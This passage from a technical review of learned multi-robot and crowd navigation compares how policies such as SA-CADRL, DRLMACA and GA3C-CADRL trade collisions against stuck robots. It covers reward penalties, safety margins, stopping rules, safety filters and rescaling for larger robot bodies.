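The first term is the penalty for a predicted collision or near miss. The second is the discounted value of the predicted arrangement, which is higher when the remaining trip is shorter. The discount uses a factor $\gamma$ below one and also depends on the preferred speed $v_{pref}$.

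Everett and colleagues use a two-agent example to show how the terms can conflict. A red agent is heading for its goal while a purple agent moves down the page at 1 m/s. The value network correctly gives the highest score to a path that passes above the purple agent, behind it. But the collision term projects the purple agent along its current line and penalises moves toward the projected position, including that path. When the two terms are added, the red agent goes straight ahead. This avoids a collision, but it is inefficient for both agents and does not account for the likelihood that a cooperative neighbour would adjust its course.

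The value network learned from runs in which the other agents reacted, so its estimates can account for some yielding, but the collision term doesn't account for any. Shortening the prediction would make the assumption that others won't yield matter less, but Everett and colleagues found that training did not converge when $\Delta t$ was much smaller or larger than one second. With a very short step, the predicted arrangements are nearly the same, and noise in the network's estimates hides the differences between them.

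A false alarm in the collision term can make an agent take a long detour or wait. If SA-CADRL used the same figures as its successor, a predicted collision carries a penalty of 0.25, and each second of travel at 1 m/s multiplies the value of arrival by 0.97. An agent 5 seconds from its goal would then accept a delay of up to about 11 seconds to avoid a move that the prediction marks as a collision.

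Larger bodies make such alarms more common. An agent with a preferred speed of 1 m/s can reach any point within 1 m in the next second. Suppose the program predicts that one neighbour will be 1 m ahead by then. If both agents have a radius of 0.5 m, the neighbour rules out 39% of the points the agent could reach, compared with 7% if both have a radius of 0.2 m. Several large neighbours can leave the agent with no safe moves, or only ones that lead away from the goal.

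Agents probably get stuck because each one predicts that its stopped neighbours will stay still for another second. When a few agents have stopped close together and each blocks the next, moving into a space that a neighbour might vacate therefore counts as a collision. No agent moves, so the predictions come true and the next calculation starts from the same positions. A person might edge forward to see who gives way, but the formula doesn't reward that.

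The constant-velocity assumption can also miss real collisions. If a neighbour driving at 1 m/s suddenly turns by 30 degrees, a second later it is half a metre from its predicted position. But Chen and colleagues' robot repeats the whole cycle ten times a second, so it usually has several chances to respond before contact. In a standoff, the situation is the same in every cycle, so repeating it doesn't help. This difference may explain why Everett and colleagues saw more stuck agents than collisions when SA-CADRL failed in larger groups, although some SA-CADRL agents did collide in their 10- and 20-agent circle tests.

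When training SA-CADRL, Chen and colleagues stored the runs that ended in collisions separately and drew on them in every update, so that the network would learn more from its failures. They describe no such store for runs that got stuck. They also trained versions of the policy to pass on a particular side, which settles many encounters before a standoff can form. This convention weakened with more agents. In two-agent tests, the right-handed version followed its rule in 98% of passing encounters and 85% of crossings, but with four agents the figures fell to 88% and 71%.

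SA-CADRL was trained on radii from 0.2 to 0.5 m, a range that includes both robot sizes in the radius comparison. This helps explain why it did not get stuck more often with the larger robots.

### DRLMACA stops, waits and wanders

DRLMACA chooses a command without making predictions or comparing candidates. Its network outputs an average forward speed between 0 and 1 m/s and an average turning rate of up to 1 radian per second in either direction, and the program picks the actual command at random from values around those averages. Fan and colleagues did not allow the robot to reverse because its laser covers only the 180 degrees ahead and cannot detect obstacles behind it.

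These limits make some situations hard to leave. Two robots that stop nose to nose cannot back away, so at least one has to turn on the spot until it faces a gap. Fan and colleagues write that their training was extremely unlikely to produce this movement, because it requires a forward speed of exactly zero. A robot also cannot detect a gap behind it until it has turned toward the gap. Because the network's input is only three recent scans, an opening drops out of that input within a fraction of a second after the robot turns away.

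The wandering near the goal has a similar cause. At full speed and full turning rate, the robot drives in a circle of radius 1 m, but it must come within 0.1 m of its goal to count as having arrived. If the goal is half a metre directly to its side, the robot must slow to 0.25 m/s to reach it on a steady curve. At any higher speed, it swings past and has to try again. Fan and colleagues do not make this calculation. Their explanation, which is compatible with this one, is that the randomness of the commands and the noise they added to the laser readings make precise movements harder to learn.

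Everett and colleagues observed that in their four-agent runs, DRLMACA robots often slowed down and stopped to let others pass, while GA3C-CADRL agents tended to move out of the way before they had to stop. One DRLMACA robot took 7.8 seconds to make a trip that took its GA3C-CADRL counterpart 5.0 seconds. Both robots arrived, but a team can deadlock if every robot waits for another to move.

This behavior may not be typical of the method. Fan and colleagues report that their policy stopped when another robot blocked it after the first stage of training, which took place in open space, but moved smoothly after the second stage, which added walls and more robots. The second-stage policy also got through the corridor where the first-stage policy had failed. The robots that Everett and colleagues describe behave like the first-stage policy, but it is unclear which stage their copy came from.

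Wandering probably contributed little to their results. In the runs they plotted, agents stopped once they were within 0.8 m of the goal, a much looser limit than 0.1 m. If the same limit applied to the 100 test cases, the stuck robots must have failed more than 0.8 m from the goal, most likely while waiting.

With larger robots, the error in clearance takes effect before these habits do. A small robot that stops at a certain laser reading still has room in front of it, and at worst it never moves again. A much larger robot that stops at the same reading may already have hit something, and it takes up more of its neighbours' paths while it stands there. Stopping to wait can therefore leave small robots stuck and large ones in a collision, which is the change Everett and colleagues measured with two robots.

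### GA3C-CADRL has no check to overrule its network

GA3C-CADRL chooses from a short list of moves. At its preferred speed, an agent can pick one of several headings up to 30 degrees to either side. At half speed or standing still, it can keep its heading or turn 30 degrees left or right. Everett and colleagues count eleven moves, although the options they describe add up to twelve. The network gives each move a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one.

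This process does not predict where the neighbours will be or check the chosen move for a collision. It therefore cannot raise a false alarm like the one in the two-agent example, but it also cannot warn of a real collision. If the network gives the highest probability to a move that leads into a neighbour, the agent makes that move.

Comparing SA-CADRL with the version of GA3C-CADRL that shares its network structure comes close to isolating the effect of this difference. The GA3C-CADRL version did much better in large groups but somewhat worse in scenes with at most four agents. Everett and colleagues explain the worse results by noting that it had to learn from scratch what a collision is, whereas SA-CADRL's constant-velocity check may be reasonable when few agents interact.

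GA3C-CADRL agents can still get stuck. During training, the program draws moves at random according to their probabilities, so an agent in a standoff eventually does something else. In use, it always takes the most probable move. If that move is to stand still for every agent in a group, their inputs stop changing and they stay where they are. The network would rarely have learned in training how bad a lasting standoff is, because a random move would usually have ended it. In the 40-agent trials, stuck agents and collisions were both too rare to establish a tendency toward either.

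The training record also doesn't show whether agents collided or got stuck. By the end, they earned an average of 0.93 per episode out of a possible 1. That shortfall would mean about 5.6% of agents collided if collisions caused all of it, or 7% got stuck if stuck agents did. Near misses and the random moves could also account for part of it.

### What a collision costs in each reward

A policy that learns from reward can only weigh a collision against a delay at the prices its designers set. The two research groups set very different ones:

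| | Everett and colleagues (GA3C-CADRL) | Fan and colleagues (DRLMACA) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1 | 15 |
| Collision | −0.25 | −15 |
| Near miss | Up to −0.1 per step, within 0.2 m | None |
| Progress toward the goal | None | 2.5 per metre |
| Fast turning | None | Up to −0.1 per step |
| Discount per step | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |

Only the ratios between rewards matter, because multiplying every reward by 15 would not change which behaviour is best. Everett and colleagues set the penalty for a collision at a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal, while Fan and colleagues made the two equal in size.

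Suppose a robot can go now, with a probability $p$ of an immediate collision, or wait $k$ steps until the way is clear. Let $A$ be the discounted reward for going now and arriving safely, and $C$ the size of the collision penalty. Going now is the better choice if

$$(1-p)\,A - p\,C \ >\ \gamma^{k} A \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \ <\ \frac{A\,(1-\gamma^{k})}{A + C}$$

If the way never clears, waiting earns nothing and the limit becomes $A/(A+C)$. For a robot 20 steps from its goal, leaving out near misses and turning penalties, the two rewards give these limits:

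| | Everett and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going now and arriving, $A$ | 0.54 | 16.8 |
| Collision penalty, $C$ | 0.25 | 15 |
| Highest risk worth taking to save 10 steps | 18% | 5% |
| Highest risk worth taking if the way never clears | 69% | 53% |

(The figures for DRLMACA assume full speed, which is 0.1 m per step. The steps in the two simulators may not last equally long.)

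Both rewards give a higher return for a dangerous push than for waiting forever, so a policy that maximised either of them perfectly would sometimes collide but almost never stay stuck for good. Stuck robots are therefore mostly a sign that the policy failed to maximise its reward. It may have lacked the necessary information, or training may never have led it to the movement that would have freed it. DRLMACA's wandering is a clear example, because its reward subtracts as much for moving away from the goal as it adds for moving toward it, apart from the discount, so circling gains almost no reward.

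The calculation also shows that the way the rewards weigh collisions against time doesn't explain why DRLMACA collides far more often than GA3C-CADRL. Fan and colleagues' reward tolerates less risk to save time, so the missing radius and the narrow range of training sizes must outweigh that lower tolerance. The weighting also doesn't explain why SA-CADRL gets stuck, since it seems to use the same collision penalty as GA3C-CADRL. That difference comes from the one-second prediction.

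The near-miss penalty may matter more than the size of the collision penalty. Fan and colleagues penalise only actual collisions, so passing with 1 cm to spare gets the same reward as passing with 20 cm. Their training encourages distance only insofar as noise and unpredictable neighbours make close passes risky. The CADRL methods penalise agents for coming within 0.2 m of a neighbour, and their agents keep roughly that distance. Chen and colleagues measured the smallest gap in each of 200 random test cases. For SA-CADRL agents without a trained passing side, it averaged 0.19 m with two agents and 0.18 m with four, just inside the penalty zone. For ORCA agents, it averaged 0.13 m in both.

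### Experiments that changed the price

Everett and colleagues left tuning the −0.25 penalty for later work, and Fan and colleagues report results for only one set of penalties. The best evidence on what a different penalty would do comes from a robot arm. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars that the policy does not observe. A collision doesn't end the episode. Instead, the arm passes through the pillar and receives a penalty for every step inside it. Hao raised this penalty from 0.2 to 10 and left the rest of the reward unchanged.

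| Penalty per step | Reached the goal without a collision | Collided | Timed out without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. At the pillar size used in training, the higher collision penalty removed most of the collisions, but timeouts replaced them and the overall success rate fell slightly. The formula predicts this shift from collisions to timeouts. The drop in success could be chance, because the first row averages 30 training runs and the second only 10, and the runs varied a good deal. The shift is large enough to take more seriously, although an arm moving among pillars is very different from a team of ground robots.

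In an earlier trial by Hao, where collisions did end the episode, the same kind of policy collided in 100% of its training episodes. Hao doesn't explain why, but the reward may be the reason. Each step subtracts 0.05 plus an amount that grows with the distance to the goal, so an episode that runs to its limit of 100 steps loses more than 5 points. If the penalty for a collision was only 0.2, as in the main experiment, the policy would lose less by crashing early than by running out of time. The rewards used by Everett and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues don't penalize standing still, so they give a policy no such reason to crash.

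*Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) reports that agents in simulated crowds reached their goals most reliably with a collision penalty of about −0.05, and did worse when the penalty was much stronger or weaker. A weak penalty hurts navigation in these simulations because collisions knock agents off course. The −0.05 can't be compared directly with the −0.25 used in the CADRL methods because the other reward terms differ, but the experiment does show that strengthening the penalty doesn't always improve a policy.

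Zhou and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Their reward is also 1 for arrival and -0.25 for a collision. They write that timeouts typically come from freezing, but their learned policies hardly ever timed out, even in the larger crowd, where collisions were common. A small collision penalty would favour collisions over timeouts, although pedestrians who never give way would also produce this pattern.

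Hao's results with larger pillars show the limits of a higher collision penalty. Hao trained the policy with pillars of radius 3 cm, then enlarged them to 5.5 cm without retraining. The arm reached its goal without a collision in 9.5% of episodes with the original penalty and in 18% with a penalty of 10. The higher penalty had increased the average clearance at the training size from about 10 to 17 mm, but the pillars' radius had grown by 25 mm. A penalty for contact is the same whether the arm clears a pillar by a millimetre or by five centimetres, so it does little to teach the policy to leave the room that a larger body would need.

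## How safety margins and stopping turn collisions into stuck robots

A success rate does not distinguish collisions from stuck robots. This matters because many changes that prevent collisions leave more robots stuck, and some other changes increase both.

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026) tested five methods on the same 500 episodes, built from recordings of 5 to 22 pedestrians. In one version of the test, the simulated people started and finished where the recorded people had, but used ORCA to avoid each other and the robot. In the other, they followed the recorded paths and ignored the robot. A robot timed out if it took more than three times as long as a straight run to the goal.

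| Method | People react: collisions / timeouts | People ignore the robot: collisions / timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0% / 23% | 26% / 13% |
| SARL | 0% / 22% | 71% / 5% |
| CrowdAttn | 0% / 0% | 44% / 1% |
| MPC | 0% / 2% | 9% / 15% |
| HiCrowd | 0% / 0% | 12% / 0% |

CrowdAttn, like SARL, is a learned policy that uses attention. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first step and plans again. HiCrowd adds to MPC a learned policy that picks a point for the robot to follow, so that the robot moves with people going its way.

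When people react to the robot, ORCA and SARL look equally good, and neither looks dangerous. When people ignore it, SARL collides in 71% of episodes and ORCA in 26%. How the robot fails therefore depends on the people around it as well as on its policy.

Robots can also time out while still moving. Among people who react, SARL's robot stood still in 5.1% of time steps and ORCA's in only 1.3%, although they timed out about equally often. ORCA's paths averaged 40 m, compared with 19 m for HiCrowd, so its robot mostly kept driving without reaching its goal. The way the researchers converted ORCA's velocities into commands for a robot that cannot move sideways may partly explain this.

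### A margin that closes a gap

The simplest protection against collisions is to plan with discs slightly larger than the real bodies. Everett and colleagues enlarged ORCA's radii by 5% because more than half of its ten-agent runs otherwise had a collision. Each run has 45 pairs of agents, so if the pairs were independent, a collision rate of about 1.5% per pair would be enough to produce that result. The enlargement reduced the collisions, but more agents got stuck, though Everett and colleagues do not say how many more.

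For two robots of radius 0.5 m, the 5% adds 5 cm to the distance between their centres, which is plenty to absorb a rounding error. But the margin applies to every gap on the floor, including those that were only just wide enough. Suppose a robot of radius $r$ has to pass between two parked robots of the same size, whose centres are a distance $s$ apart. With a margin $m$ on every radius, the planner finds a route between them only if

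$$s \ \ge\ 4r\,(1+m)$$

The table applies this to robots of radius 0.5 m when the parked robots' centres are 2.3 m apart.

| Margin on each radius | Separation needed | Spare room in the plan, each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 m | 15 cm |
| 5% | 2.1 m | 10 cm |
| 10% | 2.2 m | 5 cm |
| 15% | 2.3 m | 0 cm |
| 20% | 2.4 m | None: the gap is closed |

The physical gap is the same in every row. With a 20% margin, the robot has to go around, and if the parked robots stand in a corridor, it never reaches its goal. A margin can also put a goal out of reach. If two robots have goals 1.03 m apart, both can park without touching, but with a 5% margin the planner keeps their centres at least 1.05 m apart.

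Larger margins soon take up much of the floor. Fan and colleagues describe ORCA-DD, a version of ORCA for wheeled robots that doubles each agent's effective radius to guarantee smooth paths without collisions. They note that it has trouble in narrow passages. On a 64 m² floor, three robots of radius 0.5 m keep the centre of a fourth robot of the same size out of 15% of the area. The 5% margin raises that share to 16%, and doubling the radii raises it to 59%. NH-ORCA needs only a slight enlargement, so Fan and colleagues consider it the better method.

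### The Hybrid-RL controller

A fixed margin applies everywhere. Hybrid-RL instead changes the robot's behaviour according to the shortest distance in its laser scan, and it chooses among three controllers at every step:

- If every obstacle is farther away than a safe distance, or farther away than the goal, a PID controller drives the robot to the goal. This is a standard feedback rule that keeps correcting the remaining error.
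- If an obstacle is closer than a risk distance, a cautious version of the learned policy takes over.
- In all other cases, the learned policy drives the robot as usual.

The cautious version commands a full stop if the robot is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, half the top speed in training. Otherwise, it divides all the laser distances by 1.25, so that an obstacle 0.5 m away looks 0.4 m away. It then passes these distances to the same network and limits the resulting command to 0.5. The limit seems to apply to the turning rate as well, in which case a quarter turn takes at least 3.1 seconds instead of 1.6.

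Fan and colleagues' 2018 manuscript lists a safe distance of 0.1 m and a risk distance of 0.8 m, which cannot be right for this procedure. With those values, the PID controller would drive whenever the nearest obstacle was more than 0.1 m away, the cautious version of the learned policy would handle everything closer, and the ordinary version would never run. Yet the plotted paths show it running often. The two values may be swapped, but a risk distance of 0.1 m makes sense only if the scanner is near the front rim or the distances are measured from the robot's body. If the scanner sits at the centre of a robot of radius 0.12 m, the robot hits the obstacle before the reading falls to 0.1 m.

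In the density test, at 1 robot per square metre, Hybrid-RL robots got stuck slightly more often than those using the plain learned policy but collided much less often. Fan and colleagues explain that the plain policy is more likely to drive a robot into a nearby obstacle, whereas the more cautious Hybrid-RL keeps it safe but may leave it stuck. Some of the increase may also come from robots that would have crashed under the plain policy before they could get stuck.

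Hybrid-RL also removes a cause of stuck robots. Once the goal is nearer than any obstacle, the PID controller drives the robot straight to it, whereas under the plain policy the robot wanders around the goal. Fan and colleagues report that this made Hybrid-RL's stuck rate clearly lower than the plain policy's overall, despite the exception at 1 robot per square metre. A controller can therefore reduce both collisions and stuck robots if one part handles close approaches and another handles the reason robots fail to arrive.

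In the speed test, which raised the top speed and turning rate together, fewer than 10% of the Hybrid-RL robots collided at twice the training speed. At three times the training speed, almost none got stuck, compared with about 20% for the plain policy. A robot at 3 m/s travels 0.3 m between decisions, but the arrival zone is only 0.2 m across, so a robot that doesn't slow down can overshoot its goal. The PID controller probably prevents this by slowing the robot as it approaches.

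Abrupt switching makes a robot's motion less smooth. Fan and colleagues drove several physical robots through crowds, and one of them, a Turtlebot with a top speed of 0.7 m/s, tended to speed up and brake sharply among dense obstacles. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a training objective that favours speed. The rule that stops a robot moving faster than 0.5 m/s near an obstacle could produce the same behaviour.

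### Stopping in front of people who keep walking

Whether stopping is the safest response to an approaching person depends on what the person does next. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027) trained an agent-level policy for a service robot of radius 0.35 m, then tested it in 10,000 simulated episodes for each of three crowd sizes. The pedestrians cross a 10 × 10 m room back and forth. They steer around the robot if it is within 2 m and in front of them, but they never slow down for it, and they sometimes stop at random. The robot cannot reverse, because its sensors face forward.

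Only 0.3 to 0.4% of episodes timed out with 5, 7 and 10 pedestrians, but collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% of episodes with five people to 17.4% with ten. Malmir and colleagues call the timeout rate the standard proxy for freezing. The problem would look solved if judged by timeouts alone, and they consider the collision rate the more important finding.

They attribute both results mainly to the reward. It adds points for moving forward and subtracts 50 for a timeout, the same as for a collision, which discourages waiting. The pedestrian model also discourages waiting, because people walk into a robot that stands still. With ten pedestrians, the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38%. In 94%, the robot was within the person's field of view.

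The researchers then added a rule to the trained policy that sets the forward speed to zero whenever predicted contact is too close in time. The predicted time is the gap between the bodies divided by the speed at which it is closing:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d - (r_i + r)}{v_{\text{closing}}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the centres, $r$ is the robot's radius and $r_i$ is the pedestrian's. If the gap is 2 m and the robot and a pedestrian approach head-on at 1 m/s each, the estimated time is 1 second. The estimate is cautious because it also counts people who are getting closer but would miss the robot.

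| Robot stops if contact is less than | 5 pedestrians: collisions / timeouts | 7 pedestrians | 10 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5% / 0.3% | 8.6% / 0.3% | 17.4% / 0.4% |
| 0.5 s away | 3.8% / 0.3% | 7.7% / 0.4% | 16.4% / 0.5% |
| 1.0 s away | 4.1% / 0.4% | 8.7% / 0.6% | 19.8% / 0.9% |
| 1.5 s away | 5.2% / 0.7% | 11.2% / 1.5% | 25.2% / 4.1% |
| 2.0 s away | 5.7% / 2.4% | 14.4% / 6.7% | 30.9% / 14.0% |

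The most cautious rule made both kinds of failure more common at every crowd size. With ten pedestrians, it lowered the success rate from 78.8% to 52.9%. The 0.5-second rule helped a little, preventing 6 to 15% of collisions.

Standing still is risky in this room, as a rough calculation shows. Ten people walk at an average of 0.9 m/s, and each sweeps a strip 1.3 m wide, twice the sum of the robot's and a person's radii. If their routes were spread evenly over the 100 m² floor, one of them would head into a stationary robot about every 8.5 seconds. Most people steer around it, but the longer it waits, the more people have to.

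The simulated pedestrians probably exaggerate the danger, because a real person who notices a stopped robot can slow down or stop too. Malmir and colleagues say that the collision rate depends on how weakly their simulated pedestrians yield, and that a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people. The policy was also trained without the stopping rule, so it had not been trained to recover from forced stops. The experiment is good evidence that stopping is not automatically safe, but it doesn't reliably show how often real people would walk into the robot.

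The timeout rate in crowds also does not measure whether robots get stuck in an empty room. Malmir and colleagues retrained the policy eight times, four with the predicted contact time and four without. Six of the eight policies stood still when the room was empty, although all eight drove normally with one or more pedestrians present.

### Deadlock from a safety filter

Malmir and colleagues conclude that a stopping rule is not enough and suggest an explicit safety constraint, such as a control barrier function. This is a common way to build a safety filter, a program that changes a policy's command as little as possible to satisfy a condition that rules out collisions. In a simple version for two robots that both use the filter, each may close at most half of a permitted amount:

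$$\mathbf{u} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{u}} \lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}^{pref} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{n}_j \ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\, g_j \quad \text{for every neighbour } j$$

The policy outputs the velocity $\mathbf{u}^{pref}$, $g_j$ is the gap to neighbour $j$, $\mathbf{n}_j$ is the unit vector pointing at that neighbour, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly a gap may close. If both robots satisfy the constraint, the gap never shrinks faster than $\kappa g$. It can then approach zero but never reach it, so the robots do not collide.

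The same condition can also keep robots from ever reaching their goals. Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 1 m/s, and $\kappa$ is 1 per second. The filter starts braking when the gap falls to 2 m, and $t$ seconds later the gap is $2e^{-t}$ metres. After five seconds, the robots are 1.3 cm apart and each is moving at 0.7 cm/s. The policy commands only forward motion, so there is no sideways motion for the filter to keep.

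In open space, this deadlock breaks easily. If the robots are slightly off centre, the filter removes only the part of the velocity that points at the neighbour, and the robots slide around each other. Two neighbours make a much more stable deadlock. If a robot touches one stationary neighbour to the left of its goal direction and one to the right, the closest allowed velocity is exactly zero for any direction the policy outputs between them, so changing that direction by a few degrees doesn't help. To escape, the robot has to turn well away from its goal. The filter never produces that turn by itself, so the policy has to output it, and training without the filter does little to teach a network when to do so.

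The guarantee is weaker among pedestrians because the robot must satisfy the whole condition if a person does not help avoid the collision. When someone 0.5 m away walks toward the robot at 1 m/s, the same filter requires it to retreat at 0.5 m/s. Malmir and colleagues' robot cannot reverse, and it takes almost 4 seconds to turn around. No choice of $\kappa$ can protect such a robot from a person who keeps walking toward it until they meet.

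### The argument about freezing

The older debate about freezing also centers on whether people will make room. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause addressed the problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), and Trautman notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) that a workable path typically exists when a robot freezes.

In an abstract that fish60 (2010) posted in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010 (fish60)*, Trautman and Krause attribute freezing to planners that model people's movements independently of the robot's. They claim that neither individual predictions nor uncertainty has much to do with it. This conflicts with another natural explanation, that the robot freezes because a planner that cannot predict exactly where people will go has to keep clear of a large area around each of them. If that were the cause, better predictions should unfreeze the robot.

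A robot could freeze even if it predicted perfectly where people would walk in its absence. For example, three people might walk side by side down a corridor 3.2 m wide, toward a robot 0.7 m wide. Each person is 0.6 m wide, with 0.4 m between neighbours and 0.3 m between the outer two and the walls. From its predictions, the robot correctly calculates that it does not fit through any gap. But if two neighbours each move 0.2 m away from the other, the gap between them grows to 0.8 m and the robot can pass. A planner can find this route only if it predicts how people will respond to the robot.

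Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the motion of the robot and the people together. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates human cooperation, and develops a prediction model called interacting Gaussian processes to do this. Their 2013 paper with the same main title extended the model to people with several possible goals and tested robot navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds.

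The argument explains convincingly why better individual predictions are not enough, but the remedy is safe only if people actually cooperate. If the people in the corridor do not move apart, a robot that relies on the wider gap drives into them, whereas a robot that ignores cooperation only freezes. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, CrowdAttn never failed among people who reacted, but it collided in 44% of episodes when they did not.

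HiCrowd relies less on people giving way, because it follows those who are already heading in a useful direction. It never timed out in these tests, whereas MPC alone timed out 15% of the time when people ignored the robot. In that setting, the collision rate was 12% with HiCrowd and 9% with MPC alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### When being stuck is the lesser harm

Everett and colleagues say that a stuck agent is better than a collision in most applications. How much better it has to be depends on the exchange. A change that prevents some collisions but leaves more robots stuck is worthwhile if

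$$\frac{\text{harm of a collision}}{\text{harm of a stuck robot}} \ >\ \frac{\text{increase in stuck rate}}{\text{decrease in collision rate}}$$

In Hao's robot-arm experiment, the higher collision penalty lowered the collision rate by 5.5 percentage points and raised the timeout rate by 7.8 points, so it was worthwhile if a collision is at least 1.4 times as bad as a timeout. If the small difference in collisions is real, choosing MPC over HiCrowd among people who ignore the robot lowers the collision rate by 3 points and raises the timeout rate by 15 points, which is worthwhile only if a collision is more than five times as bad as a timeout. Malmir and colleagues' 2-second stopping rule increases both rates in their simulator, so it isn't worthwhile there however bad a collision is compared with a timeout.

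The harm of a stuck robot depends on what it blocks and on who can free it. Zhu and colleagues' robot ran in a science museum and could drive itself only while a supervisor held its handle, so the supervisor could move it if it froze. Two robots deadlocked in a narrow warehouse corridor may block the rest of the fleet until someone arrives. A robot stuck in an emergency exit could be more dangerous than one that bumps into someone at low speed.

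The collision rate also doesn't measure how severe collisions are. When Malmir and colleagues disabled the input for predicted contact time, their robot drove into people ahead of it at about 0.7 m/s, with about 12 times the kinetic energy it has at 0.2 m/s. With ten pedestrians, the 2-second stopping rule nearly doubled the collision rate, but many of the added collisions were people walking into a stationary robot, so total harm may have risen by less than the collision rate did.

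## Ways to make a policy work for larger bodies

A program can adapt a laser-based policy to a larger robot without retraining by converting every distance and speed that enters or leaves the network. Other methods train one policy on many body sizes, or produce a new policy or plan for each body. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests with a single robot, so little is known about how well they work for teams.

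### Rescaling distances and speeds

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2020), in *Map-less Navigation*, train a policy on a disc-shaped robot of one radius, then convert its inputs and outputs for robots of other radii. The conversion works because avoiding collisions among discs is the same problem at every scale. A wheeled robot with forward speed $v$, turning rate $\omega$ and heading $\theta$ moves according to

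$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega$$

Now enlarge the whole scene $k$ times, so that every coordinate, wall and radius grows by the same factor while each event happens at the same moment as before. The equations become

$$k\dot{x} = (kv)\cos\theta, \qquad k\dot{y} = (kv)\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega$$

A robot can therefore drive the enlarged path at $k$ times the speed and the same turning rate. Multiplying every distance and radius by $k$ doesn't change when two discs touch, so the enlarged run contains a collision only if the original did.

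To use this, the program divides the laser distances, the distance to the goal and the robot's current speed by $k$. It leaves the direction of the goal and the turning rate alone. If the network returns a speed $v_m$ and a turning rate $\omega_m$, the larger robot drives at

$$v_s = k\,v_m, \qquad \omega_s = \omega_m$$

For a policy trained on a robot of radius 0.12 m and used on one of radius 0.5 m, $k$ is about 4.2. When the larger robot touches an obstacle, a scanner at its center reads 0.5 m. Dividing by $k$ gives the network 0.12 m, as at contact in training, which removes the 0.38 m error. Hybrid-RL applies part of this scaling by dividing laser distances by 1.25 near obstacles, a factor that would suit a robot of radius 0.15 m.

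The larger robot performs as well in its room as the original robot would in a copy of the room shrunk by a factor of $k$, so the shrunken room has to resemble the training rooms. Everett and colleagues' four large robots on an 8 m floor would correspond to four robots of radius 0.12 m on a floor 1.9 m wide, or 1.1 robots per square metre. That is denser than the average of about 0.8 in Fan and colleagues' training, but within the range of their density test.

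Rescaling enlarges the margins a policy has learned. A policy that left a gap of 20 cm in training leaves 83 cm after rescaling, which is safer in the open but awkward in a tight passage. If a robot of radius 0.5 m has 20 cm to spare on each side, the scan its network receives shows only 5 cm. Stopping also becomes less precise, since a policy that learned to stop within 0.1 m of its goal brings the larger robot only to within 0.42 m.

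### When the scanner or the motors fall short

The argument holds only if the scanner's range and the robot's top speed also grow by a factor of $k$, which they may not on a real robot. Dividing the 4 m range of Fan and colleagues' scanner by 4.2 gives 0.96 m, so the network receives no readings from beyond that distance in training units. The larger robot would need a scanner that reaches almost 17 m to restore the full range.

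Beams that hit nothing, which read 4 m in training, cause a more immediate problem. If the program divides that reading too, the network receives 0.96 m, which in training meant a solid surface at that distance. In an empty hall, it would receive the scan of a small round room. The program can avoid this by leaving the empty beams at 4 m, but obstacles would then appear suddenly when they come within range. At the scaled-up top speed of 4.2 m/s, the robot would reach them in just under a second, compared with four seconds in training.

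Many large robots can't drive at 4.2 m/s, and a heavy load usually makes a robot slower. Zhang, Zhang and Liu handle this by keeping the shape of the path and reducing the speed along it. The path is an arc of radius

$$\rho = \frac{v_s}{\omega_s}$$

and the program picks the fastest pair of speed and turning rate that keeps $\rho$ the same and respects the robot's limits. Suppose the network returns 1 m/s and 0.5 radians per second. The ideal command for the larger robot is 4.2 m/s at the same turning rate, an arc of radius 8.3 m. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, it follows that arc at 1 m/s and turns at 0.12 radians per second.

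Walls and parked robots don't move, so whether a robot hits them depends only on its path, and driving slowly only adds time. In tests with physical robots, lowering the maximum turning rate from 90 to 30 degrees per second raised the time for one course from 32 to 49 seconds for a small robot and from 47 to 79 seconds for a medium one, but their routes stayed similar. Under a strict time limit, some of these slower runs would count as stuck.

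Moving neighbours are harder to avoid because timing matters too. The network learned how far each command takes the robot in a tenth of a second, and a full-speed command now covers only a quarter of that distance, so a gap between two pedestrians may close before the robot gets there. The network can change course as new scans arrive ten times a second, but it never trained with a robot that lagged behind its commands in this way. The lag also varies between commands, because a command to turn on the spot is slowed only if it exceeds the turning limit.

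Finally, the robot may be larger while its neighbours are not. After rescaling, a person of radius 0.3 m appears to a robot of radius 0.5 m as a disc of radius 0.07 m, which is smaller than any robot in Fan and colleagues' training.

### Twelve robots in twelve rooms

Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested the method in simulation on 12 robots with radii from 0.2 to 0.75 m, each alone in an identical room. The goal was 3 m from the start, behind a wall with a narrow gate, and a wider gate lay to the left. Robots with a radius of up to 0.25 m drove almost straight through the narrow gate. Those with a radius of 0.3 m or more took the wider one. The largest robot was 3.75 times the size of the robot used in training, slightly less than the factor of 4.2 discussed above.

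For comparison, Zhang, Zhang and Liu also trained a policy that received the robot's radius as an extra input, with radii drawn at random between 0.2 and 0.5 m. It reached the goal at radii below 0.3 m, though by less direct routes, and always crashed at 0.5 m and above. They conclude that such a policy can't drive robots outside its training range. But it already failed at 0.5 m, the upper end of that range, where it didn't have to extrapolate.

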